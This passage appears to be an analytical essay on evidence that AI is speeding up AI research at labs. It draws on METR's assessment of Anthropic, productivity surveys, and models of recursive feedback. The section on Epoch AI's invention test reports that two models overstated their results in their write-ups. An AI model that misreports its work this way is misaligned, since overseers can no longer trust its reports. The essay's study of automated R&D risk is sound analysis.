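| Company | Reported change | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8-fold | Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–24 |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | Productivity gain that staff attribute to AI |
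| Anthropic | From 1% to 26% | R&D that AI completes with only high-level supervision |
| OpenAI | 100-fold | Share of research compute that runs internal coding agents |

An eightfold increase in code raises research output by less than eightfold, because coding is only part of the job and people write more code when it takes less effort. If research output depends on code with a weight of one-third and on everything else with a weight of two-thirds, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

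Survey results depend heavily on how people understand the question. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. Speed tends to overstate value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. They thus expected the next year of AI progress to raise value by a smaller proportion than the last, which doesn't fit feedback that keeps getting stronger.

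Anthropic's surveys have additional problems. METR (2026), in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, criticised an earlier survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, asks what question produced the fourfold productivity figure and how long staff spent answering it.

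Randomised experiments avoid self-reports, but they have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR asked experienced developers to do some tasks with AI and others without, and the tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, METR (2026) found that developers were leaving out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The study probably also missed some of the keenest users of AI, so it likely underestimates how much AI speeds up developers' work.

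METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem and comes close to the experiment described at the start. Participants each had eight hours of active time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster, and were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. If this speed-up applied to all research, it would exceed the 15% threshold only if the models were less than about four points apart on the Epoch index. If it applied only to labour, and labour were half of research effort, the gap would have to be less than about two points. However, METR tested only one task, and making a script faster is the kind of easily measured problem that suits AI best.

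Anthropic's 26% is the only figure that measures how much research AI does largely on its own. If AI could do an unlimited amount of that share of the work but didn't help with the rest, the gain in labour would be at most 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5, according to the earlier formula for partial automation. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping with work that people still direct.

The share of work left to people fell from 99% to 74% in five months. At that rate it would halve in a year. A 50% yearly fall is faster than the 42% that would let a fixed staff keep tripling its research effort if σ is 0.5, but slower than the 54% required if σ is 0.3. Five months is a weak basis for a trend, and Anthropic's own staff decide what counts as high-level supervision.

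### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work.

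METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
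|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways to analyse the same data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate is lower when it includes other developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make comparisons with them misleading.

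Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, but considers this very uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more when progress began to speed up in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

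Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on redacted material. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

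Anthropic was more cautious in its public statements than in its internal ones. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

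Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly caused it, as a warning threshold. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed this threshold. However, a laboratory's progress can double in pace without becoming self-sustaining.

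### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Capability depends on both software and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. It has to improve 3 times as fast if software and compute contributed equally to past progress, and 2.5 times as fast if software contributed two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

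Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, labour has to increase four- to ninefold, the square of the speed-up in software. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates a present speed-up of about tenfold, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold with the company's internal models.

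The last step of her argument shows how the pace of progress could reveal feedback. Suppose that AI tripled the speed of software research once and then added no further speedup. With an r of 1, a β of 0.5 and other research inputs still tripling every year, software progress would fall back to about 1.6 times its old pace within a year. To keep the pace at triple, AI's contribution or some other input has to keep growing. An acceleration that lasts is therefore better evidence of feedback than one of the same size that has just begun.

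Even a tenfold speed-up is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' result. If labour is half of research effort, the speed-up raises total effort only about threefold. Spread over 16 points, that increase is 7% per point, and over more points it is smaller. The loop would still be below the threshold with an r of 1, but almost exactly at the threshold with an r of 2.1.

The estimate falls considerably if experimental compute rose above its old trend. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since Tadepalli's argument concerns all research compute.

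Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software progress has tripled while compute has stayed on trend, labour must have increased about sevenfold. If compute has also risen to three times its trend, labour must have increased only threefold. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Extra compute may itself result from better AI, because better models earn more revenue. But a laboratory with fixed compute would lose the part of the acceleration that came from additional chips.

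### Other explanations and tests of invention

Even if Anthropic's models have improved unusually fast, a feedback loop may not be the cause. The cause could instead be a single jump in model size, which would produce a one-time improvement before progress returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone could fit a sudden step with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend.

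The strongest reply is that the unreleased models don't fit this pattern. Including them raised METR's estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, but after a single step the estimate should have fallen. METR's conclusion about training compute also counts against the single-step explanation, as does Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But much of this evidence comes from inside the company, and outsiders can see little of it.

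Another objection is that benchmark scores may exaggerate progress on real research, because AI could improve quickly at problems with clear answers while making little progress on the open-ended parts. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, and many problems in that work have clear scores. Progress could therefore accelerate in a narrow area even if AI remained poor at other work.

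Tests of AI on whole research problems give sceptics their best evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

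Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

Results are better when the task is smaller or the goal is clearer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. TasteVal found that the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. But recent models still fail most of the complex debugging problems in developers' own tests.

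Anthropic's AI may have sped up its researchers a great deal even if it cannot invent a new training method, because invention takes up only part of their time. But tasks that every project needs and AI cannot help with still limit the speed-up. For Cotra's tenfold estimate to hold, these tasks must take up less than 10% of researchers' time. If they take up more, either additional compute accounts for much of the progress or progress has less than doubled.

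Epoch AI's task may also have been unusually hard. The standard was a successful human method, and most human attempts to invent one fail too. A laboratory doesn't need an AI that succeeds every time if it can run many attempts and recognise the good ones. But the overstated write-ups suggest that recognising them is still difficult, and checking false successes would use staff time and compute, which are already scarce.

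### Figures that laboratories could publish

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that the laboratories already know or could measure. Cunningham and colleagues think one of the most important is how fast software efficiency grows inside the laboratories. Outsiders have had little reliable information on training compute since 2024, so they cannot tell whether r is closer to 1 or 2. If the laboratories published the compute used for each new model, including post-training, this range would narrow. If they also published results from training runs of several sizes, outsiders could see how much of the efficiency gain depends on large scale.

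OpenAI could fill another gap in the data by publishing the share of its research budget that goes to coding agents and how fast that share is growing. Separate figures for researchers and engineers, and for experimental compute over time, would help outsiders check Tadepalli's argument that additional compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Laboratories could also report what share of their technical advances AI produced, weighting each advance by how much it improved the software. Without the weighting, a hundred small speed-ups would count for more than one new training method. The weighted share would be more informative than the number of lines of code or automated tasks. Tests on real training problems could compare what a laboratory achieves by spending the same money on people, on AI or on both.

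Surveys could be improved with little effort. METR recommends larger samples and finer answer options, and Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the wording of its questions and the views of senior staff on a precisely defined speed-up. Asking how much more the newest model helps than the previous one would be more useful than asking again about the total benefit of AI.

Repeating METR's pilot inside a laboratory at every major release would give the most useful figure. Teams with equal compute would work on several real research problems, using either the old model or the new one. Dividing the percentage gain in research output by the gain in capability would give the percentage gain per point of capability, which Cunningham and colleagues could only infer from a staff survey. A laboratory could publish that figure without revealing how it trains its models.
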